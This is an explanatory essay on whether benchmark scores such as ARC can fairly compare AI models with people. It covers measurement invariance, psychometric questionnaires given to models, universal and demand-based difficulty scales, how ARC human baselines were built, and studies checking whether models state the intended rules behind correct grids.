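In practice, nobody can see the ability scores, but the pattern of answers hints at a problem. The model solved the two items that people find hardest and failed the two they find easiest, which would be strange in a person. o3-preview showed a milder version of this pattern when it failed some very easy ARC puzzles, as Chollet noticed in 2024.

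Evidence from other tests suggests that the order of difficulty often differs between people and models. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between how hard mathematics problems were for models and how hard people had rated them, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the mismatch may come from the raters, because the human figures are ratings rather than success rates. According to the literature review in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

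Changing how a question is presented can also shift its difficulty for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English questions with their translations. On a mathematics benchmark, an average of 48% of the items became significantly easier or harder for models relative to the other items. ARC puzzles contain no words, but they also undergo a kind of translation, since people usually see a coloured picture where models get rows of numbers.

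A direct check on ARC would need results for each task from many people and many models. Researchers could then match people and models with similar total scores and see whether they tend to solve the same tasks. But what would count as a representative sample of models is unclear. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of these derive from very few originals, so they shouldn't be treated as 4,500 independent test-takers.

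### Reading human traits from human tests

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the same trait in the model. One reason they give is that the test's intercepts and loadings were estimated from human data and may be different for a model. The other is that psychologists arrived at constructs such as extraversion by studying the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives, and a model's behaviour may vary in entirely different ways. If it does, even a perfectly adjusted test would have no such trait to measure.

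The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the comparison. It doesn't show that AI models lack the traits, and Sühr and colleagues say nobody can prove that models have no personality. But researchers can check whether the measurement model behind a test explains machine answers as well as it explains human ones.

Sühr and colleagues do this in the paper's appendix for one item of a personality questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). They also gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, treating each run as a respondent. For GPT-4, the loading was only 0.25, barely above the item's loading on neuroticism (0.24), and open-mindedness accounted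 for about 6% of the variation.

This example illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence about models in general because it concerns a single item and a model from 2023. The differences between runs also come from random sampling within one model, which is quite unlike the differences between 100 people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. However, they report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different characters, also failed to produce invariance.

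In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) looked at behaviour instead. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a practical task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

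The models' test scores didn't match what they did in the practical tasks, even though other results looked reassuring. The correlations between scores and behavior were all weak or negative, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of words about warmth and kindness, a stereotype that can hurt women's chances of being hired. The reassuring results came from comparisons within the tests themselves. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people in a comparison group. The scores also correlated with one another as theory and human studies predict. Models with higher sexism scores, for instance, tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47).

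Much of this does not carry over to reasoning tests. The questionnaires measure opinions, and a model that has learned to reject offensive statements can score well without behaving better elsewhere, an explanation Jung and colleagues suggest themselves. An ARC puzzle requires a correct grid, which a model can't produce just by giving the socially acceptable answer. Sühr and colleagues' complaint that personality comparisons are too easy to pass also applies less to ARC. Average human scores on a personality questionnaire lie near the middle of the scale, and a model can land there by always picking the same option. To match people on ARC, a model has to get every cell right in dozens of grids.

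In models, the questionnaires correlated with each other as they do in people, but they didn't predict behaviour. The same could be true of ARC, so a correlation with other reasoning benchmarks wouldn't show that ARC predicts how well a model reasons at work.

Models can also fail reasoning tests in ways that people would find odd. Lin cites an experiment on false beliefs, in which the test-taker must work out what a character wrongly believes about an object. GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was placed *on* a box instead of *in* it. Someone who saw only the 97.5% score would have credited the model with an understanding it lacked. GPT-4 is old, and later models may well handle this change.

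### A small program with an ordinary IQ

A student program written two decades before language models took intelligence tests showed how little a score can mean. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which was about 960 lines of Perl code. It identified each question's type from its format, and a small change could make it fail. It then ran through a short list of rules. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, grew by a constant factor, or followed another familiar pattern. For word puzzles, it tried entries from a word list until one fitted.

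On 12 IQ tests, the program scored 96 on average and above 100 on eight of them. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by reformatting most of the questions and by giving it the average result of guessing on questions it couldn't take in, such as pictures (a quarter of a point if there were four options). Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, with low scores where the questions required general knowledge or language. People's scores vary between tests too, but a gap of more than 50 points would make a psychologist doubt that the tests were measuring one thing.

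Nobody involved thought the program was intelligent. In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have computers take a specially designed set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) used the program in their reply, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better guide for AI than chess or quiz shows. But psychologists had refined these tests on people for over a century, and the tests rested on many assumptions that hold for almost all people.

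For number series and distorted letters, the human loadings did not show what success or failure meant in a machine. Number series have high loadings because people's success on them depends strongly on general intelligence, but the Perl program's success depended on whether the pattern was on its list. People read distorted letters almost without thinking, yet the task was so hard for computers at the time that websites used it to keep out automated visitors, in the tests known as CAPTCHAs.

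Detterman's side could have responded by choosing only the IQ questions that machines couldn't yet answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that this would turn an intelligence test into a sophisticated CAPTCHA. The test would separate people from current machines, and its makers would have to revise it every year to keep ahead of AI.

Part of this criticism applies to ARC, because ARC Prize also picks tasks that machines fail and has replaced its test twice. But ARC tasks, unlike distorted letters, were designed to require abstract reasoning, and picking the ones machines fail is a reasonable way to measure the remaining gap. It also makes the test less suitable as a common scale, because a model's low score partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks.

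### Common ground and universal tests

To address the invariance problem, ARC restricts its tasks to core knowledge priors so that education and language can't give either people or machines an advantage. This removes some of the most obvious reasons an item might be harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

Shared priors make a comparison fairer, but they can't establish that the items work the same way in people and models. A child learns what an object is by seeing and handling things, while a model may have to recover the same object from digits spread over several rows. Models may also have practised similar puzzles, which can make some items much easier for them. The Perl program is another reason for caution, since continuing a number series also requires hardly any knowledge of the world.

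Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to build universal tests for people, animals, machines and groups of these. They argued that machines have no normal population, because a programmer can make a machine behave in any computable way. A machine could, for example, fail all the easy items and solve all the hard ones. An item's difficulty therefore has to be defined by the task itself, not by average results from a sample of machines.

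Hernández-Orallo had tried this in 1998 with a set of letter series called the C-test. The difficulty of each series was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate it. This idea comes from the same branch of mathematics as Chollet's later definition of intelligence. The series ranged from 7 to 14 instructions, because shorter ones looked trivial and longer ones were very hard for people. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQs, but the Perl program scored slightly better than people.

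Later attempts had similar problems. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that some simple algorithms could beat people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks that the algorithms hadn't seen before.

Universal tests solve the problem of norms, since their difficulty levels don't depend on any sample. But the length of the shortest program depends only on the task, while how hard a task is for a particular solver also depends on what the solver already has. A series that a person has to puzzle over may already be in a program's list of patterns. So a universal test can put people and machines on the same scale and still fail Meredith's definition.

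### Scales based on what a task demands

A newer approach, also involving Hernández-Orallo, rates the demands of each question before anyone answers it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rating guides, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Each guide runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and each step up is meant to reduce the number of people who could succeed to about a tenth.

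The researchers had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A false-belief puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five of the researchers.

A model's ability on one scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. To find that level, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve, which usually falls as the demand rises. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

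This separates ability from the choice of questions. Llama's average on the natural-science questions was 62%. Adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower the average to below 40%, but Llama's ability would still be 4.3. This matters for ARC, where scores fell sharply when harder puzzles replaced easier ones. Estimating ability in this way could, at least in principle, show whether a lower percentage comes from a harder test or a weaker model.

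The scales also predict success on new questions. A predictor used the 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess. Given a question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first better odds about 84% of the time (chance would be 50%). This fell to 81% for kinds of task that the predictor hadn't been trained on, and to 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy. That may be the same measure for GPT-4o, on which the predictor did best, rather than the share of correct predictions.

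These results are evidence that the ratings reflect something about what makes questions hard for models. To compare models with people, researchers would also need to know that a level-4 question makes the same demands on both. Zhou and colleagues set the levels using a rule of thumb about how many people would succeed, which doesn't establish this.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They took questions with known human success rates, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and estimated what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. Since the original samples were often schoolchildren or other special groups, they used a language model to adjust the rates for age, education and other differences. They tested this method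 on subgroups with known results and report low errors for the best version.

They also address the objection that difficulty works differently in people and AI. They argue that, given a good measure of difficulty, the errors of the two are correlated. For instance, longer additions are harder for both, and so are tasks that take people more time. Correlated errors are encouraging, but correlation is a weaker condition than invariance. In the example with intercepts of 0.5 and 0.8, models could find every item easier than equally able people do, and the order of difficulty could still be the same for both. Using a language model to estimate the human yardstick adds another uncertainty, because its estimates for people in poorly studied countries may be wrong.

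This reply comes closest to answering the invariance objection because it makes the objection testable. Researchers could fit the same curves to people's and models' answers to the same questions, then check whether the ratings have the same effect in both. This hasn't yet been done for ARC, which isn't among the 20 benchmarks, and both studies used only text. The natural place to start would be the one of the 18 scales that covers learning concepts and drawing abstractions from examples.

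### Human taxonomies and the general factor

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten broad abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. The abilities include on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and speed.

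Testing ten abilities is better than inferring them all from one kind of puzzle, especially for the claim that a model is as intelligent as a person. But it doesn't solve the invariance problem, because it still applies human ability categories to machines. Psychologists grouped tasks under one ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and models may not follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues also borrowed from human psychology, but they deliberately left out working memory and processing speed because they considered these categories uninformative for AI systems. The two teams therefore disagree on which human abilities are worth measuring in a machine.

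The last reply relies on the correlation between scores on different tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on most others, and psychologists call what the tests share the general factor, or *g*. Similarly, a model that beats another on one benchmark often beats it on many more. If models have a general factor too, perhaps a reasoning test measures general intelligence in them as it does in people.

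But a general factor only describes how the members of a group differ from each other, and it can have different causes in different groups. Sühr and colleagues point out that among models it might reflect size and the amount of training data. Larger models trained on more text get better at most things at once, whereas differences in intelligence between people do not come from such large differences in how much they have read. The factors also depend on which models are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues note that two analyses of language models, only months apart, found different factors.

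An identical general factor in people and models would show only metric invariance, meaning that the same items have high loadings in both groups. The intercepts could still differ, so a person and a model with the same score could have quite different abilities.

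## Reading the human baseline

A human baseline is the human result that a model's score is compared with. Published baselines for ARC range from about 50% to 100%, sometimes for the same version. Most of the variation comes from whose results the researchers counted and how they combined them.

| Human figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: 98% | the better of two testers on the private tasks |
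| ARC-AGI-1: 64% | the average online worker on the public evaluation tasks, with three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2: 60% | the average tester |
| ARC-AGI-2: 100% | the share of tasks that at least two people on a panel solved |
| ARC-AGI-3: 100% solvable | the share of games that at least two people finished |
| ARC-AGI-3: a score of 100% | roughly, the action count of the median player among those who finished each level |

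### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

The 98% human score for ARC-AGI-1 comes from one person. Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. These two people were probably not typical. Chollet and colleagues write in their paper on ARC-AGI-2 that highly intelligent people could easily solve more than 97% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

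In *Fast and Flexible* (2021), an early study, Johnson and colleagues found that ordinary people solved 84% of tasks on average, but they tested only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set. LeGris, Vong and colleagues covered all 800 public tasks in *H-ARC* (2024). They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after every attempt whether it was correct. They averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks.

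Models get only two attempts. With the same limit, the workers averaged 60.2% on the evaluation tasks, but ARC Prize (2025) listed the human average as 64.2% in a table whose notes describe all scores as two-attempt results.

The 60.2% average is uncertain partly because 242 of the 946 people who worked on evaluation tasks left before finishing. The average would have been 52.4% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 65.4% if they had solved them all. Workers got $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately. LeGris and colleagues warn that different pay, time pressure or recruitment might have produced a different average. They treat the average as a measure of performance under these conditions, and judge human competence by whether anyone could solve a task at all. About ten people tried each evaluation task, and 98.8% of the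 tasks were solved by at least one of them.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with abstract reasoning. More than a quarter of the wrong evaluation answers had the wrong grid dimensions, and 9.2% were copies of a grid already on the screen, which may have been a way of giving up.

### An average near 60% on ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, the foundation tested people itself. Over 400 people attended supervised 90-minute sessions and earned $115–150 plus $5 per solved task. Together they made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs (a test grid and its correct output) and solved 62%. The benchmark excludes many of these pairs.

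For the tasks that did, the launch post lists a human average of 60%, while the paper gives 66% across all attempts, or 75% when every task counts equally. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the easy training tasks raise these averages. It estimates from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives an average panel of 9–10 people per task, so the post puts the human average at 53% or lower.

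That estimate depends heavily on the panel size. The paper's totals imply only about seven attempts per test pair across all the candidates. If the semi-private tasks had panels of seven, 4.8 solvers would mean an average of nearly 70%. I would take 60% as a rough middle value and would not conclude much from a model scoring 55% or 65%.

### Why "humans solve 100%" describes a panel

The launch post lists a second human score for ARC-AGI-2, 100%, for "at least 2 humans". It means that at least two people on each task's panel solved the task, or at least one of its test grids, within two attempts. This requires surprisingly little of any one person. Suppose ten people try a task independently, and each has the same chance *p* of solving it. Subtracting the chance that nobody solves it and the chance that exactly one person does gives:

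```
P(at least two solve it) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10 · p · (1 − p)⁹

p = 0.6:    1 − 0.0001 − 0.0016  =  0.998
p = 0.3:    1 − 0.028  − 0.121   =  0.851
p = 0.1:    1 − 0.349  − 0.387   =  0.264
```

If each member has a 60% chance of solving a task, a panel almost never fails, and even at 30% it succeeds 85% of the time. But one person with a 60% chance on every task would solve only about 72 of the 120 semi-private tasks. Even someone with a 98% chance on every task would have only a 9% chance of solving all 120, and the LessWrong post's author knows of nobody who has.

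A panel of ten people with two attempts each also gets up to 20 tries at a task, while a model gets two. To score a model the same way, researchers would have to run it ten times and count every task it solved in at least two runs.

The panel figure supports the claim it was designed to test, that people without special training can find the answers. It isn't a target score for models, and it isn't comparable with the 98% for ARC-AGI-1. Comparing the two would make ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people, although Chollet and colleagues deliberately made it harder.

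### Discarding the tasks that people failed

The two-solver rule also determined which tasks stayed in the benchmark. According to the LessWrong post, more than 300 candidates did not meet it. Any set built this way is "100% solvable by humans", regardless of how hard the candidates were.

Discarding tasks that too few people solved also raises the human average, but the effect looks modest, from 62% of attempts on all candidates to 66% on the final tasks. Some of that increase is luck. A task that only 10% of people can solve still passes a ten-person panel about 26% of the time. When it does, an average of 2.3 people have solved it, so its recorded success rate averages 23%. A fresh panel would probably do somewhat worse on the hardest tasks that passed. Selection had the opposite effect on machine scores, because the foundation removed tasks that brute-force programs had solved.

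The LessWrong post suggests that the human average may also be low because some tasks have several equally valid answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and allows two attempts partly for that reason. If ambiguity were widespread, even a perfect solver would score well below 100%, and the post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. An OpenAI model has since scored 95.8%, so unless many tasks had leaked, a good solver must be able to find the accepted answer to most of them in two attempts.

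Limited effort is a more likely explanation. As the post points out, people who have 90 minutes and are paid $5 per solved task earn the most by quickly moving on from hard tasks.

### The median finisher in ARC-AGI-3

At a testing centre in San Francisco, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, usually with about ten people per game. Each person had one attempt per game and had never seen the game before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. Otherwise, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, its developers studied where players got stuck and revised it. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts.

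ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In 15 games, fewer than half the players finished.

The baseline is the median action count among players who finished the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 players finished the sixth and last level, so its baseline is the action count of the slower of those two. The median player completed two levels, which earns at most 3/21, or 14%, for the game under the benchmark's scoring formula.

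A score of 100% therefore means performing much better than a typical person. That standard is also imprecise, because the last levels count the most and often the fewest people finish them.

### GPT-6 Astra against the baseline

Under the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer per level.

ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which leading models, once they understand a game's mechanics, play about as efficiently as people.

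SARBLOH, an agent that writes its own search programs, shows the same pattern (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). In one run on the public games, it cleared 143 of 183 levels and matched or beat the baseline on 66% of those. Its median action count was 0.77 times the baseline, but its total score was only 59.4%. The efficiency figures leave out the 40 levels it never cleared, which may well have been the hardest. This omission matters much less for Astra, which scored 98.6% in the run discussed above.

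Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn these games in very few moves, but weaker evidence that people can't. The testers earned $5 for finishing a game and apparently nothing for saving moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person a fraction of a second, so trial and error is a sensible way to finish quickly. A model can reason for any length of time before each move. People who earned a bonus for each move saved would probably have set a tougher baseline.

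The comparison is also with the median finisher. *ARC-AGI-3* tracks a stricter baseline, the fewest actions anyone needed on each level in a first run. Beating the median doesn't show that Astra would beat this stricter baseline.

### Pay, time, pictures and tools

| | People in the ARC-AGI-3 tests | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | a coloured picture | a grid of colour codes |
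| Instructions | a short prompt and the available actions | the same |
| Time | 90 minutes per session, at most 30 per game | no limit on thinking between moves |
| Memory and tools | no scratch pad or code interpreter | its own notes (Standard) or preserved reasoning (Provider Adapter) |
| Payment or cost | $115–140 per session, plus $5 per finished game | $26,098 (Standard) or $17,332 (Provider Adapter) for the semi-private games |

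ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information. This is true of the content but not the form, since people see a picture and a model gets 4,096 numbers. The foundation argues that the format isn't what holds models back, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it suitable software. This shows that a model can handle the format in that game with help, but the format could still be a handicap elsewhere.

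The people tested had no scratch pad, but they needed one less than a model does. A person can remember the last ten minutes of play without writing anything down, whereas a model on the Standard harness keeps only its notes. Being able to run code gives a model a bigger advantage, and ARC Prize attributes the results of its experimental runs with a code interpreter to the model and its tools together.

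People cost less per game than Astra. ARC Prize calculates that people cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's cheaper run works out at about $315 per game. If people finished 42% of the games, as on the public set, each finished game would cost about $35, including the bonus. On ARC-AGI-2, people cost more than GPT-5.2. The LessWrong post cites $1.90 per task for GPT-5.2, at a score of 52.9%, while ARC Prize reports $17 per task for people. ARC Prize also prices the energy that a tester's brain uses at 0.6 cents per session. That figure makes people look much cheaper than models because it compares an electricity cost with the retail price of a commercial model.

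Reported times for people to solve the grid puzzles vary just as much. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and about 5 minutes for one in the second, although the second version's paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes. The workers in LeGris and colleagues' study took 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the first version's evaluation tasks, including the time to draw the answer.

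### Using the puzzles to compare people

Chollet deliberately kept ARC close to the format of IQ tests (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019), which raises the question of whether the puzzles can also measure differences between people.

People's scores differ more than they would if everyone were equally likely to solve each task. In LeGris and colleagues' study, 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If each participant had tried five random tasks with the same 64% chance of solving each, about 11% would have solved them all and 0.6% none. Dropouts explain part of the gap, since someone who left after one task could only score 0% or 100%. But only about a quarter of the participants left early.

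Five tasks are too few to rank anyone, though. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a longer test, CogARC, which has 75 puzzles from ARC's training set and allows three attempts at each. Forty people recruited through a university job board and supervised by an experimenter over video call averaged 89.5%. An online group of 220 averaged 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%, after the researchers excluded anyone with ten or fewer correct answers. The groups differed in recruitment, pay, supervision and interface, any of which could have contributed to the nine-point gap.

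A test that ranks people needs reliability, which means that it would put them in much the same order if they took it again. The Kuder–Richardson 21 formula gives a rough estimate from the number of items *n*, the mean number correct *M* and the standard deviation *s*. For the supervised group, the published averages give:

```
reliability  =  n / (n − 1) · (1 − M · (n − M) / (n · s²))
             =  75 / 74 · (1 − 67.1 · 7.9 / (75 · 7.65²))
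             ≈  0.89
```

A reliability of 0.89 is good, since the maximum is 1, but it comes from only 40 people. By the usual correction for test length, a five-task version would have a reliability of about 0.35.

Reliable scores can still reflect something other than reasoning, since lasting differences in effort or in skill with the drawing tool would also make scores consistent. The usual check is whether scores correlate with those on an established reasoning test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Neither study included such a test.

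The indirect evidence from CogARC is mostly encouraging. In the online group, puzzles with more complex rules were harder (a correlation of 0.61), and people spent longer on harder puzzles before making their first edit (0.69). Grid size and the number of colours made no significant difference. People started drawing sooner as the session went on but became slightly less accurate, which suggests they weren't just learning a trick, though tiredness could have hidden some learning.

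The mistakes are harder to rank. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 71 people gave one of three common wrong answers on their first attempt, and only 54 gave the correct one. Many of the 71 had probably applied a sensible rule that wasn't the intended one, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't distinguish them from people who guessed.

The results for ARC-AGI-2 are ambiguous. Faster participants tended to be more accurate, which points to real differences between people. But no factor in the survey, including mathematical background and self-reported skill at puzzles, clearly predicted performance. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. A noisy measure would also give this result, and participants attempted on average only about 33 of the 1,848 test pairs.

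ARC Prize's task selection also doesn't show whether a task can rank people by reasoning ability, because the foundation counted how many people solved each task, not which people. If five out of ten people solve a task, it helps to rank them only if those five are the best reasoners, rather than a random five. Tasks that everyone solves can show what a machine lacks, but they don't measure differences between people. In CogARC's supervised group, 24 of the 75 puzzles were solved by everyone. ARC-AGI-1 can also hardly separate people who all score around 97%.

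The human baseline also has no norms for converting a score into a percentile or an IQ. Someone who solves 70% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at home can't make that conversion because the testers were paid volunteers who worked under time pressure on different selections of tasks.

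## Finding out how the answers were reached

Even with a fair human baseline, equal scores can come from different methods. A student who copies from a neighbour can get full marks without knowing the subject, and a well-prepared student can fail because of nerves. Psychologists distinguish performance, the observed score, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend both terms to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

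An ARC score measures only performance. To learn about competence, researchers can ask the solver to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then check whether the stated rule is the one the task's author intended.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies how answers were reached on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks simpler than ARC's own. Each task focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Every concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, and the researchers count each grid as a task, for a total of 480.

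The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the grids as text (rows of integers) or as images, and could run Python code in only some of the tests. They had one attempt at each task and had to return the output grid and a rule in plain language. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the grids as images, drew the output grids with an editing tool and described their rules.

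The team then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something other than the concept behind the task, while a wrong rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average.

In one task, the solver has to delete the top and bottom objects. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations, so it counted as unintended, but it led to a wrong grid. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

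An invented version of the task shows how a rule like Gemini's can fit. All the shapes here have two cells, so only the colour codes matter:

```
Demonstration             Test        Intended      Gemini's
                                      rule          rule
1 1 0 0     0 0 0 0       4 4 0 0     0 0 0 0       4 4 0 0
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0 4 4 0  →  0 4 4 0       0 1 1 0     0 1 1 0       0 0 0 0
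0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0 0 2 2     0 0 0 0       0 0 2 2     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
```

In the demonstration, both rules keep shape 4. In the test, the intended rule keeps the middle shape, while Gemini's rule removes the shapes with the two lowest codes and keeps the one with the highest. A person who sees blue, yellow and red shapes would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no obvious order.

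An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. Another task asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-lowest code, which happened to be correct.

### Right grids and intended rules

Given the puzzles as text, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right at medium effort without Python, while people got 73%. The team classified Claude's and Gemini's rules only from runs with Python, so the table uses runs with Python for all three models. Its last column combines the published shares for right and wrong grids.

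| Solver | Right grids | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Tasks with the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 18.6% | 57.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 7.3% | at least 54% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
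| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39.4% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got about 76% of the grids right but stated the intended rule in only 57% of tasks, so its accuracy overstates how often it found the intended rule. With images, accuracy understates this for all three models, which found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

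When the tasks were presented as text, Claude found the intended rule as often as o3 did, although o3 solved 20 percentage points more of the tasks. A smaller check without Python, in which each model attempted 48 test grids three times, gave a similar result. The three models' accuracies ranged from 61% to 74%, but the share of their rules that were the intended ones ranged only from 56% to 60%. Some of Claude's low accuracy came from formatting errors. In the main test without Python, its score would rise from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets, commas and similar errors.

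The comparison with people is less certain. About 19% of the human rules for right grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended and wrong rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the headline gap. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong grids.

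People saw images, whereas the models did best on text. People who had to work from rows of digits might also notice patterns in the digits, but the researchers didn't test this. All three models are from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

A later revision of the paper includes a small test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC itself. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on the public evaluation tasks fell from 77–81% to 63–67% for ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 13–17% for ARC-AGI-2. The drop could be due to numerical shortcuts, training on puzzles in the usual format, or the symbols being harder for the model to read.

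### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than apply it to one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on this, using the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving the task in the usual way, a model had to use the demonstrations to:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule
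- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that the researchers had corrupted
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Each test took place in a separate conversation, and programs checked the answers. The researchers also made 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which they estimate are harder than ARC-AGI-1 but easier than ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: right grids | ARC-AGI-1: passed all five tests | P-ARC: right grids | P-ARC: passed all five tests |
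|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Much of the drop on ARC-AGI-1 is arithmetic, as in the stricter scoring of Humanity's First Exam, because a model with an independent 84% chance of passing each of five tests has only a 42% chance of passing them all. To separate this effect from real gaps in understanding, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least one test in 25.5% of trials when given all five tests once, compared with 20.2% when given a single kind of test five times. This small difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) without the test that asks for a new pair. Most of these failures therefore look like general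 unreliability.

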